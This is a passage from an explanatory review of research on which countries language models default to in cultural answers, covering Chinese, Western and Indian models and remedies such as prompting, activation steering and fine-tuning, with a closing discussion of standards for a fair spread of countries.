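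## Whether models built outside the West answer differently

If instruction tuning influences which country a chatbot names, who does the tuning could matter, because a company in China can choose different examples and raters from a company in California. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that this makes little difference. They argue that tuning homogenises answers, overriding whatever a model learned in pretraining, and they cite Alibaba's Qwen models as a non-Western example. Other researchers find that a model's answers do reflect its developer's country. Which view the evidence supports depends largely on whether researchers ask the model for an example, a verdict in a dispute or an answer to a survey.

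### Which countries Chinese models name

In the 24-language survey, the two Chinese models' country counts were much like those of the other models. Both named Japan more often than any other foreign country. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next made 1,861 foreign references to Japan, 483 to the United States and 434 to China. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 2,104 to Japan, 1,006 to the United States and 608 to China. Among references to the 12 countries with published counts, China's share was 11% for Qwen3-Next, 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and between 6% and 10% for the six Western models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at the top of that range.

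It is much more visible in the English comparison of base and tuned models. The table shows average counts for the three Qwen2.5 models and for the five models from Meta, Google and Mistral. Each arrow points from the base average to the tuned average.

| Models | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from Alibaba | 154 → 384 | 463 → 312 | 45 → 214 |
| Five from Western companies | 145 → 315 | 201 → 361 | 85 → 27 |

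After tuning, both Alibaba's Qwen models and the Western models named Japan much more often, and the two groups' counts for the United States moved closer together, which fits the idea of homogenisation. But counts for China fell in all five Western models and rose in the Qwen models, from 32 to 310 in the 7-billion-parameter model, from 35 to 140 in the 32-billion one and from 67 to 192 in the 72-billion one. Alibaba's models went from naming China about half as often as the Western models did to naming it about eight times as often.

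Fernandez de Landa and colleagues don't mention this increase. They write that tuning reduced references to China on average, but the average in their table rose from 70 to 97, entirely because of Qwen. Missing answers don't explain the rise, because even among answers that gave a usable place, the smallest Qwen model named China 24% of the time, up from 3%.

Surprisingly, every Qwen base model named the United States more often, and China less often, than any Western base model did. Alibaba's pretraining therefore gave China no advantage in English, at least with the prompt the researchers used for base models, and the preference for China appeared only after tuning.

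Mistral AI is a French company, but tuning its 7-billion-parameter model cut references to France from 41 to 18, while references to the United States rose sharply. The company's later Magistral Small named France more often than any other model in the 24-language survey, with 632 references, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was close behind with 587. It is unclear whether Alibaba's newer models still favour China in English, because the published total for Qwen3-Next combines 23 languages.

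On factual questions, Chinese models look more American. The rise in American bias that Mor-Lan and colleagues found after tuning also appeared in Qwen and Zhipu's GLM-4. The researchers attribute it to tuned models' longer lists of answers, so it doesn't contradict the fall in Qwen's American count on CROQ. (The Emirati model Falcon 3 was the clearest exception to the overall bias.)

### Taking sides in a dispute

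The largest national difference appears when models judge a conflict between countries. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short accounts of disputes, such as one in which a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked the models which of the two countries had acted more justifiably.

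The main test doesn't require the model to write anything. The researchers read the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token and calculate the log-odds:

log *p*(A) − log *p*(B)

A score of 0 means no preference, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favoured country, and 3 means about 20 to 1. A model might prefer whichever country comes first, so the researchers swapped the order and averaged the two scores. They also asked the opposite question, which country acted less justifiably, and based their main results on the 31 accounts in which the preference usually reversed, as a real preference should.

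The base version of Qwen2.5 7B was close to neutral about China, at −0.15. The tuned version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Tuning also moved GLM-4 and Baichuan 2 towards China, by 1.36 and 0.42, but both ended up close to neutral. The fourth Chinese model, Yi 1.5 from 01.AI, moved slightly away from China. All three Western models also moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

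Six of the seven families thus moved towards their maker's side, but this is only limited evidence of a pattern. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives *p* = 0.032. Two families are hard to interpret because Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either letter and GLM-4's base model behaved as if it had already had some tuning. For the Western models, moving towards "their maker's side" also means only moving away from China. In English, the tuned Mistral model was biased against France as well, and it favoured France only when the prompt was in French.

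Qwen's preference is well supported, but it shrank when Bladon and Bent asked the model for a sentence or two of explanation before its choice. Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference by about 56% on the original question and 36% on the opposite one, but didn't remove it.

This is a different kind of preference from the one in CROQ. In the disputes, Qwen2.5 7B favoured China most strongly when the opponent was Japan, with a score of +4.39, or odds of about 80 to 1. Yet in CROQ the same tuned model named Japan slightly more often than China or the United States. A country only needs customs that the model can easily describe to serve as an example, whereas siding with it in a dispute requires a judgement about who was right. A model can therefore use Japan as its example when discussing festivals and still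 favour China in a dispute between the two.

The two preferences might still have a common source. Qwen's bias was about as strong in routine disputes over trade or sea borders as in politically sensitive ones over sovereignty. It also extended to eight invented countries, of which Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. This looks more like a generally favourable association with China than a rule about certain topics, and such an association could also make Qwen more likely to choose China as an example. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether Alibaba intended the bias or produced it by accident while training for something else.

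Models' descriptions of politicians provide similar evidence. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that models from different regions made different moral judgements of the same prominent people. It also reports that some Chinese models have an international focus and others a domestic one, which is another reason not to treat Qwen as typical of them.

### Values that stay close to American ones

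On surveys of personal values, models' answers differ little by country of origin. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models two sets of questions that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. One was a questionnaire with 36 items on moral concerns such as loyalty, purity and equal treatment. The other was 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The researchers standardised the ratings to remove any general tendency to score high or low, then compared each model's pattern of answers with each person's.

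All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference. On the World Values Survey, Chinese models leaned towards Americans slightly less than American models did, but this difference was a tenth the size of the overall lean. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, also had little effect.

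The moral questionnaire is a poor test of Chinese values, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. But every model's answers leaned towards the Americans' by much more than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey, which separated the two populations properly, gave the same result.

Luther and Brown found an even larger gap in DeepSeek-V3.1 with their six-dimension questionnaire. When the prompt named no country, the model's scores differed from the American scores by a total of 52 points and from the Chinese scores by 258. No American model was as close to the United States. The next closest model, OpenAI's GPT-5, differed by 87 points.

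The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person from a named country. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered as an average Chinese person, its distance from the Chinese scores fell from 258 to 180, but it was still closer to the American scores (143). It came closer to the Chinese scores when answering as an average Indian (134). Among the eight models answering as a Chinese person, Claude Opus 4 was closest to the Chinese scores (135) and the older DeepSeek-V3 was furthest away (189). The results therefore give no evidence that DeepSeek's models reproduce Chinese survey answers better than their foreign competitors do.

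The individual distances deserve some caution. When the prompt named no country, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were closest to Iran, which is hard to explain by anything in their training. The prompts were also in English. But the finding that Chinese models have American-leaning values doesn't depend on this questionnaire, since Haslett and colleagues reached it with other surveys, in both English and Chinese.

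*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were built. The study asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, each in its "native" language, whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site. For example, the American models tended to agree that "unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

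However, the main comparison used only statements on which the two groups had answered differently, so it can show the direction in which they differ but not how often they agree. If American and Chinese models gave the same answer to nine statements in ten and differed along national lines on the tenth, this method would show a national difference, while a full survey would show that the models were nearly alike. The two results are therefore compatible, since Chinese models may be a little closer to Chinese opinion than American models are and still be much closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion.

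Some developers have tried to keep their models from answering like Americans. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), DeepSeek removed text that reflected specifically American views from the training data for DeepSeek-V2, and the model then did worse on tests of agreement with Americans. Haslett and colleagues note that the Chinese government also requires domestic models to embed socialist values. But a small version of DeepSeek-V2 was among the 20 models they tested, and it too answered the moral questionnaire more like Americans. Filtering out political views may not change everyday attitudes to authority or fairness.

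### Models built for one country or region

Many governments now support "sovereign" models, which they expect to reflect local life better than foreign ones. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) calls this expectation a strong assumption behind the trend. The most detailed test of it so far comes from India.

In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues compared six Indian models with six global ones. They first used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place each model on a map of national values. With the standard prompt, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models were. The researchers then chose 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. Three of the Indian models leaned significantly towards American answers and the other three were roughly neutral. Matching local opinion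 isn't always an obvious goal, though. About half of the Indians surveyed said military rule would be a good way to govern the country, while Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, an answer many developers would prefer.

Knowledge of customs is a less debatable standard. Developers built four of the Indian models by training a global model further, so Agarwal and colleagues could check whether the extra training helped. They used multiple-choice questions about customs, 46 on India and 20 on the United States. Each arrow in the table points from the global model's accuracy to the Indian model's.

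| Global model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on India, and only by three points. Another test used Indian etiquette scenarios, in which the prompt named India and the model had to decide whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Sarvam-M's accuracy was 35%, compared with 61% for the Mistral model it came from. Some of these losses may have little to do with culture, because the researchers compared the Indian models with the developers' own tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which may be better at following instructions. Three of the four Indian models also got worse on American customs, which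 suggests some general loss of ability.

In a writing experiment closer to an open cultural question, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts in English, including essays on their favourite food, festival and public figure. Some received suggestions from Sarvam-M or OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. Much like GPT-4o, it suggested pizza or sushi, and Oprah Winfrey or Malala Yousafzai. For festivals, however, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When the system prompt identified the user as Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, so its earlier choices reflected a default rather than a lack of information about India.

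In East Asia, the language of the question seems to affect answers more than the maker's country does. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, put 70 questions about "your country", such as its name or its dialling code, to a Korean, a Japanese, a Chinese and an American model. When they asked the Japanese model Rakuten 7B in English, 64% of its answers were right for the United States and 19% for Japan. When they asked the Chinese model Qwen1.5 in Korean, 39% were right for Korea and 13% for China. The one exception was the Korean model Bllossom, which gave slightly more Korean than Japanese answers to questions in Japanese. The model's origin had more influence on answers about regional disputes, such as who owns the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. The Qwen results also showed more national influence on political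 judgements than on ordinary facts.

Researchers have also tested models from other regions, but not for which countries their answers default to. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines how well models capture local values, and includes current Japanese and Korean models and the Southeast Asian SEA-LION. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) includes Arabic models such as ALLaM, Fanar and Jais-2 in a study of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Nobody appears to have put CROQ's questions to any of these models, or to have published a comparable test of a model built in Africa.

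Such a test would be most informative for Arabic or African models. Results from Japanese models would be the hardest to interpret, because American and Chinese chatbots already name Japan so often when answering in English that a Japanese model could do the same without any influence from its developer.

### Can reused models or borrowed data explain it?

A regional model built from an American or French one also inherits what that model learned in pretraining. This fits the Indian results, where Sarvam-M and the others mostly kept or lost the knowledge they started with. Some newer models are still built this way, including one of the Japanese models in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, which is a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

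Reuse can't be the whole explanation. Krutrim-2, which the Indian company Krutrim appears to have trained from scratch, was one of the three models that leaned towards American opinion. Alibaba and DeepSeek also do their own pretraining, yet Alibaba's base models named the United States more often than the Western ones did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the most American survey answers of the eight models that Luther and Brown tested. A developer can carry out every stage of training itself and still rely on text from the web, nearly half of which is in English.

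The tuning data may be just as important. Agarwal and colleagues read the Indian developers' technical reports and found that almost every model relied on instruction datasets that were either translated from English or very small. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra all used machine translation, and the original Hindi material was limited to sources such as 6,000 articles from the how-to site WikiHow. Translation doesn't change the setting of an example, so an English answer about planning a Thanksgiving dinner is still about Thanksgiving in Hindi. The researchers suspect that this imbalance, together with the one in pretraining, is the main cause, but they didn't train a model on original Indian data to test this.

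Tuning on answers from American chatbots could spread the same defaults. If Alibaba had tuned its Qwen2.5 models only on such answers, references to China should have fallen, as they did in all five Western models. They rose in all three Qwen models, so something in Alibaba's own examples or ratings probably favoured China. References to Japan rose about as much as in the Western models. The companies may have used similar or shared material, or pretraining may have already inclined all these models towards Japan. Developers publish too little about their tuning to decide between these explanations, and Bladon and Bent couldn't identify which stage of tuning had moved Qwen towards China.

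## Whether prompts and training can widen the range of countries

A chatbot could keep returning to the same few countries because it learned little about the rest, which only new training data can fix, or because it doesn't use what it learned, which a better prompt may fix. The 2023 Thanksgiving study suggested that ChatGPT had the knowledge but didn't use it unless the request named a culture, and later research mostly supports this.

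Most remedies researchers have tried tailor answers to one chosen country. Spreading answers over many countries when nobody has chosen one is a separate task, and few studies have measured it.

### Naming the country

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is the usual colour there. The model could give the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it.

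To see how common this is, the researchers asked seven models 11,974 questions about five countries. Each question had two possible answers, one of them American. Some asked which name the user was more likely to have or which city the user lived in, and others were about food, customs and laws. The researchers asked each question both in the local language, without naming a country, and in English, after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The share of local answers was usually more than 10 percentage points higher with the English version. The gap was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 22 and 20 for their larger versions.

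Part of the gap comes from the test's design. The two versions differ in language as well as in whether they name the country, so a model with weak Bengali would show a gap whatever it assumed about the user. Questions about names and cities also make up 60% of the total, and "I live in Turkey" makes their answers nearly obvious. In Gemma 2 9B, naming the country raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% for cities, but only from 75% to 86% for a set of questions about customs.

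The American questions avoid the language problem, because both versions are in English. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer 60% of the time with no country named and 90% of the time after "I live in the United States". So English alone did not reliably make the model answer as if the user were American. A harder test had five options, one per country, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The same model chose the right country's answer 22–42% of the time with no country named and 84–91% of the time with the country named.

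The models' cultural knowledge has gaps. Models still made errors on LocQA when the question named the locale, and telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer as a Chinese person moved its survey answers only part of the way towards those of Chinese respondents. But for everyday customs in these five countries, the main problem was that the models didn't use information they had learned.

The gap also shrank greatly when Veselovsky and colleagues put only a single word, such as "baklava" or "ruble", before the question. Many real questions contain such hints, so misplaced answers may be less common in ordinary use than in the tests.

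Naming the country also has drawbacks. The researchers gave five models 24 writing tasks, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 replies to each. The replies were more alike when the country was named. Their average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. GPT-4o, used as the judge, also rated the replies as more stereotypical. Some increase in stereotyping is unavoidable, because a story that isn't set in a particular country can't stereotype one.

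These tests measured accuracy, similarity and stereotyping, but didn't count how many countries appear in answers when the user names none. Naming a country lets a user avoid the model's default range of countries but can't change it.

### Steering the model's internal state

Steering is a way to get a local answer without changing the prompt. While the model is writing, a program alters its internal state at one or more layers, the successive stages of its computation. In the simplest version, which Veselovsky and colleagues used, the researchers record the internal state for many prompts that name Turkey and for the same prompts without Turkey. The average difference between the two is a steering vector. The program then adds the vector to the internal state at one layer:

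*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the internal state, *v* is the steering vector and α sets the strength.

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* builds the vector from parts people can interpret. The researchers started with 4,334 short statements about customs in 22 countries, about half written by GPT-4.1. As the model processed each statement, a second network called a sparse autoencoder split its internal state into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable subject, such as olive oil or British politics. The researchers kept the features that best predicted which country a statement was about, and averaged their activity to get a profile of each country. To steer towards Japan, they subtracted the average profile of the other countries from Japan's, converted the result back into a vector and added it to the internal state.

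The paper illustrates the method with invented numbers for three features: rice, baseball and tea. Their average activity is 4.67, 0 and 1.67 for Japan, 0, 4.33 and 0 for the United States, and 0, 0 and 5 for the United Kingdom. Subtracting the average of the other two countries from Japan's profile leaves 4.67 for rice, −2.17 for baseball and −0.83 for tea. Steering towards Japan would strengthen rice and weaken tea. Tea does appear in the Japanese examples, but it appears more in the British ones. The method strengthens whatever sets a country apart from the others, which could easily push the text towards caricature.

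The researchers tested steering on the same 24 writing tasks, with two other language models as judges. For Gemma-2-9B, the judges compared steered replies with replies to a prompt that named the country. They found the steered reply more faithful to the target culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. The steered reply also contained rarer cultural references in 53% of comparisons, while the prompted reply did in 17%. Combining steering with naming the country worked better than either method alone.

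For Thailand, steering did better than naming the country in the prompt in 19 of 25 comparisons and worse in three. For Egypt, it did better in five and worse in 11, although it helped when the prompt also named Egypt.

The paper also reports a concentration index, which is 0 when replies resemble all 22 countries equally often. It fell from 0.333 with no country named to 0.115 with the country named and 0.051 with steering. The two lower figures pool replies aimed at each of the 22 countries in turn, so they aren't direct evidence of a wider spread in answers to open questions. A model that matched its target country every time would score close to 0, even if its replies without a target resembled only a few countries. A developer could still widen the range by steering each reply towards a country picked at random, though the study didn't try this.

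The effect on quality is less clear. The researchers used fluency only to rule out steering strengths that produced poor text, and they didn't score stereotyping, though some of their examples suggest they should have. When they asked for a review of an imaginary gadget and steered towards India, the model described a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a scent of turmeric, which the judges rated 7 out of 10 for faithfulness. When they named Egypt in the prompt and also steered towards it, the boy with the kite became Ka-Ra, and his kite had hieroglyphs and a picture of the god Horus. That story scored 6, one point more than the story produced by naming Egypt without steering, though it sounds more like ancient Egypt than modern Egypt.

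Veselovsky and colleagues did measure stereotyping in their simpler version. GPT-4o rated the steered replies less stereotypical than replies to prompts that named the country in every language except French, although the difference in Bengali was negligible. The steered replies were also more varied, but steering was less effective than naming the country at producing local answers. On the two-option questions, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer in 55–62% of cases with neither method, 67–78% with steering and 86–91% with the country named.

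Steering towards one country can also produce answers from another. When the researchers asked the steered model to describe a traditional dance, the French vector produced the cancan and the Russian one the khorovod, a circle dance, but the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which comes from the Levant, and the Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, which comes from southern India. These are single examples, but *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* similarly found that steering towards Japan also made replies more like those for South Korea and China.

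Ordinary users can't apply either method, because steering requires access to the model's internal state. Developers could, but they would first need to know which country the user wants.

### Telling the model where the user is

A chatbot company often knows roughly where its users are and could add the country to every request. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects answers to requests that have nothing to do with place. They told five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of 193 countries the user was in, then gave them 100 such requests.

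Without a location, the models mentioned the country in at most 0.04% of their replies. When the researchers put the location in both a short user profile above the request and the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation), the rate rose to between 10% for GPT-5-nano and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. For instance, when asked to write a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the smallest effect, mentioning the country in 3.8% of replies when the location was only in the system prompt. These figures may be a little high, because the system prompt also included an instruction to avoid being generic, which could encourage local detail.

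Even when an empty profile listed the location as "Unknown", Llama 3.1 8B referred to the location in 0.5–2.9% of replies, and models wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". When the profile gave a real location, all five models mentioned the user's country most often for users in Oceania and least or second least often for users in Asia.

Col and Chan treat these mentions as a fault, which is fair when the user asks for a metaphor or an action film. But an open cultural question doesn't specify a country, and the user's location can supply one. Models that use a location with so little reason would probably also use it when asked about dances or festivals. Answers to users in 193 countries would then cover more countries in total, although each user would see more of their own. However, the study included no such questions and didn't measure the spread of countries, so it can't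 show whether a user in Thailand would get a Thai dance rather than a Japanese one.

The side effect may be hard to remove by training. Fine-tuning on neutral replies made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B and increased the mentions in Qwen3-8B. The researchers never explained in their prompts when to use the location and when to ignore it, so clearer instructions are an obvious next step.

### Asking for several answers

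Other remedies do not specify a country and try to make the answers more varied. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for a single joke tends to give the most typical one, while asking for a distribution lets it show the full range.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on American states rather than countries. When models only had to name a state, they kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet had to give probabilities, their average over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The difference between the two distributions was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means they are identical.

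Matching the pretraining text would not necessarily give a good spread of countries. If Verbalized Sampling completely reversed the effect of tuning, the answers would resemble those of CROQ's base models. Japan's share would probably fall, but the United States would take a clear lead and the range of countries would grow only modestly.

A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), casts doubt on whether the probabilities help at all. It compares Verbalized Sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them when the plain prompt let it list up to 100 answers, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The gap was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, at 92% and 89%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list. The test measured coverage of correct answers,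 and neither paper's results on lists show how evenly a chatbot would choose among countries if it then had to pick one.

Another approach varies the language or the imagined user. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) describes sending a model several versions of a request and combining the replies. One version might be in Chinese and describe a user with a Chinese name who was born in Beijing. The language of a question strongly affects the country in CROQ's answers, so this approach should widen the range, but mainly to the cultures the researcher chose to include.

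Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, vary only the language in which a model reasons before it answers. They begin the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" translated into Hebrew or Danish, for example, and then make the model write its final answer in English.

Their test comes closest to measuring country spread. They used questions about everyday culture from BLEnD, a collection in which each multiple-choice option belongs to one or more countries. Each model answered every question 15 times, and the researchers calculated the normalised entropy over the countries it chose. The table shows the results.

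| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| More random sampling | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Asking for novel answers | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Question in 15 languages | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning in 15 languages | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Reasoning in many languages gave the most even spread in all four models, though it was only slightly better than translating the question. Sampling more randomly barely helped. This makes default sampling settings less likely to explain much of the difference between CROQ's base and tuned models, although this test used different models and a different kind of question.

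Some of the new answers may just favour European countries, because 11 of the 15 languages are from Europe and none are from India or sub-Saharan Africa. The entropy doesn't show which countries gained. A model that reasons badly in a language might also choose almost at random, which would raise the entropy. On other open-ended prompts, Xu and Zhang found that reasoning in a language other than English lowered the average quality score by 1 to 2 points out of 100. The options were also fixed in advance, and a model that can pick a Bulgarian answer from a list may still never give one when it has to supply its own example.

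### Changing the training data

Prompts have to be repeated in every conversation, whereas training could change a model's default. But the best-known training methods are designed to make a model follow a named culture more closely or to improve its knowledge of one region, not to change its default.

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, describe CultureSPA, a method that needs no new cultural data. They had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 questions similar to those in the World Values Survey. The model answered each question first with no culture specified, then as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept the roughly 62,000 answers that changed when the prompt named a country, assuming these were the most informative about that country, and fine-tuned the model on them.

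Xu and colleagues then measured how closely the model's survey answers matched the majority view in each country, on a scale up to 100. The average was 62.3 with no country named and 66.2 with the country named. After fine-tuning, it rose to 67.3, or 68.0 for a variant that also took into account how the culture relates to others. Most of the gain therefore came from naming the country. The fine-tuning examples also named a country, so they didn't train the model on what to assume when the user names none. The study tested only survey agreement and left open-ended conversation to later research.

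*CRAFT* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, does add knowledge. The researchers searched a large collection of English web text for passages with at least two local keywords, such as "Merlion" and "National Day Parade" for Singapore. A language model wrote questions and answers from these passages, and the researchers added 20,000 of them to 50,000 general examples to fine-tune Mistral 7B. The resulting model scored 68.3% on multiple-choice questions about Singapore, compared with 62.6% for the same model tuned on the general examples alone. The gains were smaller for the Philippines (46.4% to 49.2%) and the United States (65.5% to 67.1%).

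The automatic search made mistakes, and one of the published examples for Singapore is about Kuala Lumpur. Still, the results suggest that local text already on the web can fill some gaps in a model's knowledge. The tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the Singapore version would mention Singapore more often in open answers.

More recent projects have similar limits. *PLURAL* (2026) provides training data on values for 20 countries, chosen to represent different cultural groups, but a model can learn Zimbabwean values without using Zimbabwe as an example. Other new methods aim at variety in general, such as *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which uses special markers to switch a model between different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets a developer control how varied the answers are, and reports that this preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics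 and code. Neither appears to count the countries mentioned in answers, and a model could vary its ideas and wording a great deal while still writing about Japan.

A developer could rewrite the answers to open cultural questions in the SFT data so that they cover many countries. Training on these answers would plausibly widen the model's range, since tuning has already shifted the country preferences of GPT-2 and Alibaba's models. But nobody appears to have tried this on a chatbot and then counted the countries in its answers to open questions.

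## What the concentration means for users around the world

Whether Japan's 27% share of the English answers in CROQ is too large depends on what spread across countries would be better. At least five standards are reasonable, and the same model can do well by one and badly by another.

### Five standards for a good answer

Suppose 1,000 people ask chatbots in English what traditional dances exist, and the chatbots name countries at the same rates as they did across all of CROQ's English questions. Japan would come up 274 times, the United States 192 times and India 66 times. Nigeria would come up 17 times at most, because that count also includes Kenya, Australia, Ireland and other English-speaking countries. The table compares these numbers with what each standard would require.

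| | Japan | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models' answers | 274 | 192 | 66 | 17 at most |
| Equal mention of every country | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mention by population | 15 | 40 | 180 | 30 |
| The spread of human answers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The user's own country, for users in Nigeria | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Asking the user before answering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

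The models named India about 13 times as often as they would have if they had named every country equally, but less often than its share of the world's population would warrant. They named Japan far too often by both standards.

A company might prefer to compare its chatbot's country mentions with where its own users live. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reports that India had 100 million weekly users in February 2026, out of about 800 million worldwide. A chatbot that mentioned countries in proportion to those users would name India 125 times in 1,000, nearly twice as often as the models did.

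The other standards have counterparts in research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values and perspectives. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Choosing the population is difficult. Chatbots name the United States too rarely to match the American undergraduates who mostly named it when asked for a country, but if the population were people in Lagos, the main fault would probably be the lack of Nigerian answers. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general system like ChatGPT, and point out that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people give each answer. Matching a population also means repeating its common answers more often, including any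 harmful ones.

They call a model steerably pluralistic if it can answer faithfully from a given perspective, such as that of a particular culture. If that perspective is the user's own country, the same English answers would be right 19% of the time for an American, 7% for an Indian and less than 2% for a Nigerian. The rate would be highest, at 27%, for an English speaker living in Japan. But steering a model with a broad label such as "Nigerian" can lead it to stereotype the people it describes.

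A model can ask the user instead of guessing, but this becomes tiresome if every question about food or music leads to another question. CROQ can't test this approach because it instructs the model to choose a place.

A chatbot could also give many answers at once. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* mentions the view that current training already allows for this, because longer replies tend to include a few perspectives. But no readable reply could cover the dances of nearly 200 countries, so a reply still has to leave most of them out. The selection can be uneven. For example, the factual lists that Mor-Lan and colleagues collected often added an American answer to the local ones.

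The right standard also depends on the question. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types by which differences between answers would matter to a user. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get the same answer every time, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers and variety is welcome. In the study, 22 people judged whether 105 pairs of replies were meaningfully different. Half were given a definition of meaningful difference for each type of request, and half used their own. The two groups' majority judgements agreed closely (correlation 0.90).

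None of the eight types covers a question whose single right answer depends on where the user lives. A Bolivian who asks about the retirement age is not helped by a chatbot that rotates evenly through 20 Spanish-speaking countries. The chatbot has to answer for the place where the user lives, or ask where that is. Mentioning countries equally or proportionally makes sense for dances and festivals, where any country's answer is true.

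### What three users can expect

An English speaker in Nigeria gets the fewest answers about their own country. If they ask 60 cultural questions without hinting at a place, and the chatbot has to choose one each time, CROQ's averages imply about 16 answers about Japan, 12 about the United States, four about India and at most one about Nigeria. Questions about law carry more risk. Wang and Suresh found that chatbots usually assume American rules when they have to give a single answer in English. An ordinary conversation would often contain a clue, such as a price in naira, that makes a local answer more likely.

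A Spanish speaker in Bolivia who asks the same 60 questions would get about 39 answers about Spanish-speaking countries, five about Japan and three about the United States. About 16 of the 39 would be about Mexico. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that Spain and Peru are also frequent in Spanish, but give no figure for Bolivia. A count of countries would not reflect that an answer about Peru is closer to home for this user than one about Mexico, since Peru and Bolivia share a border and many Andean traditions.

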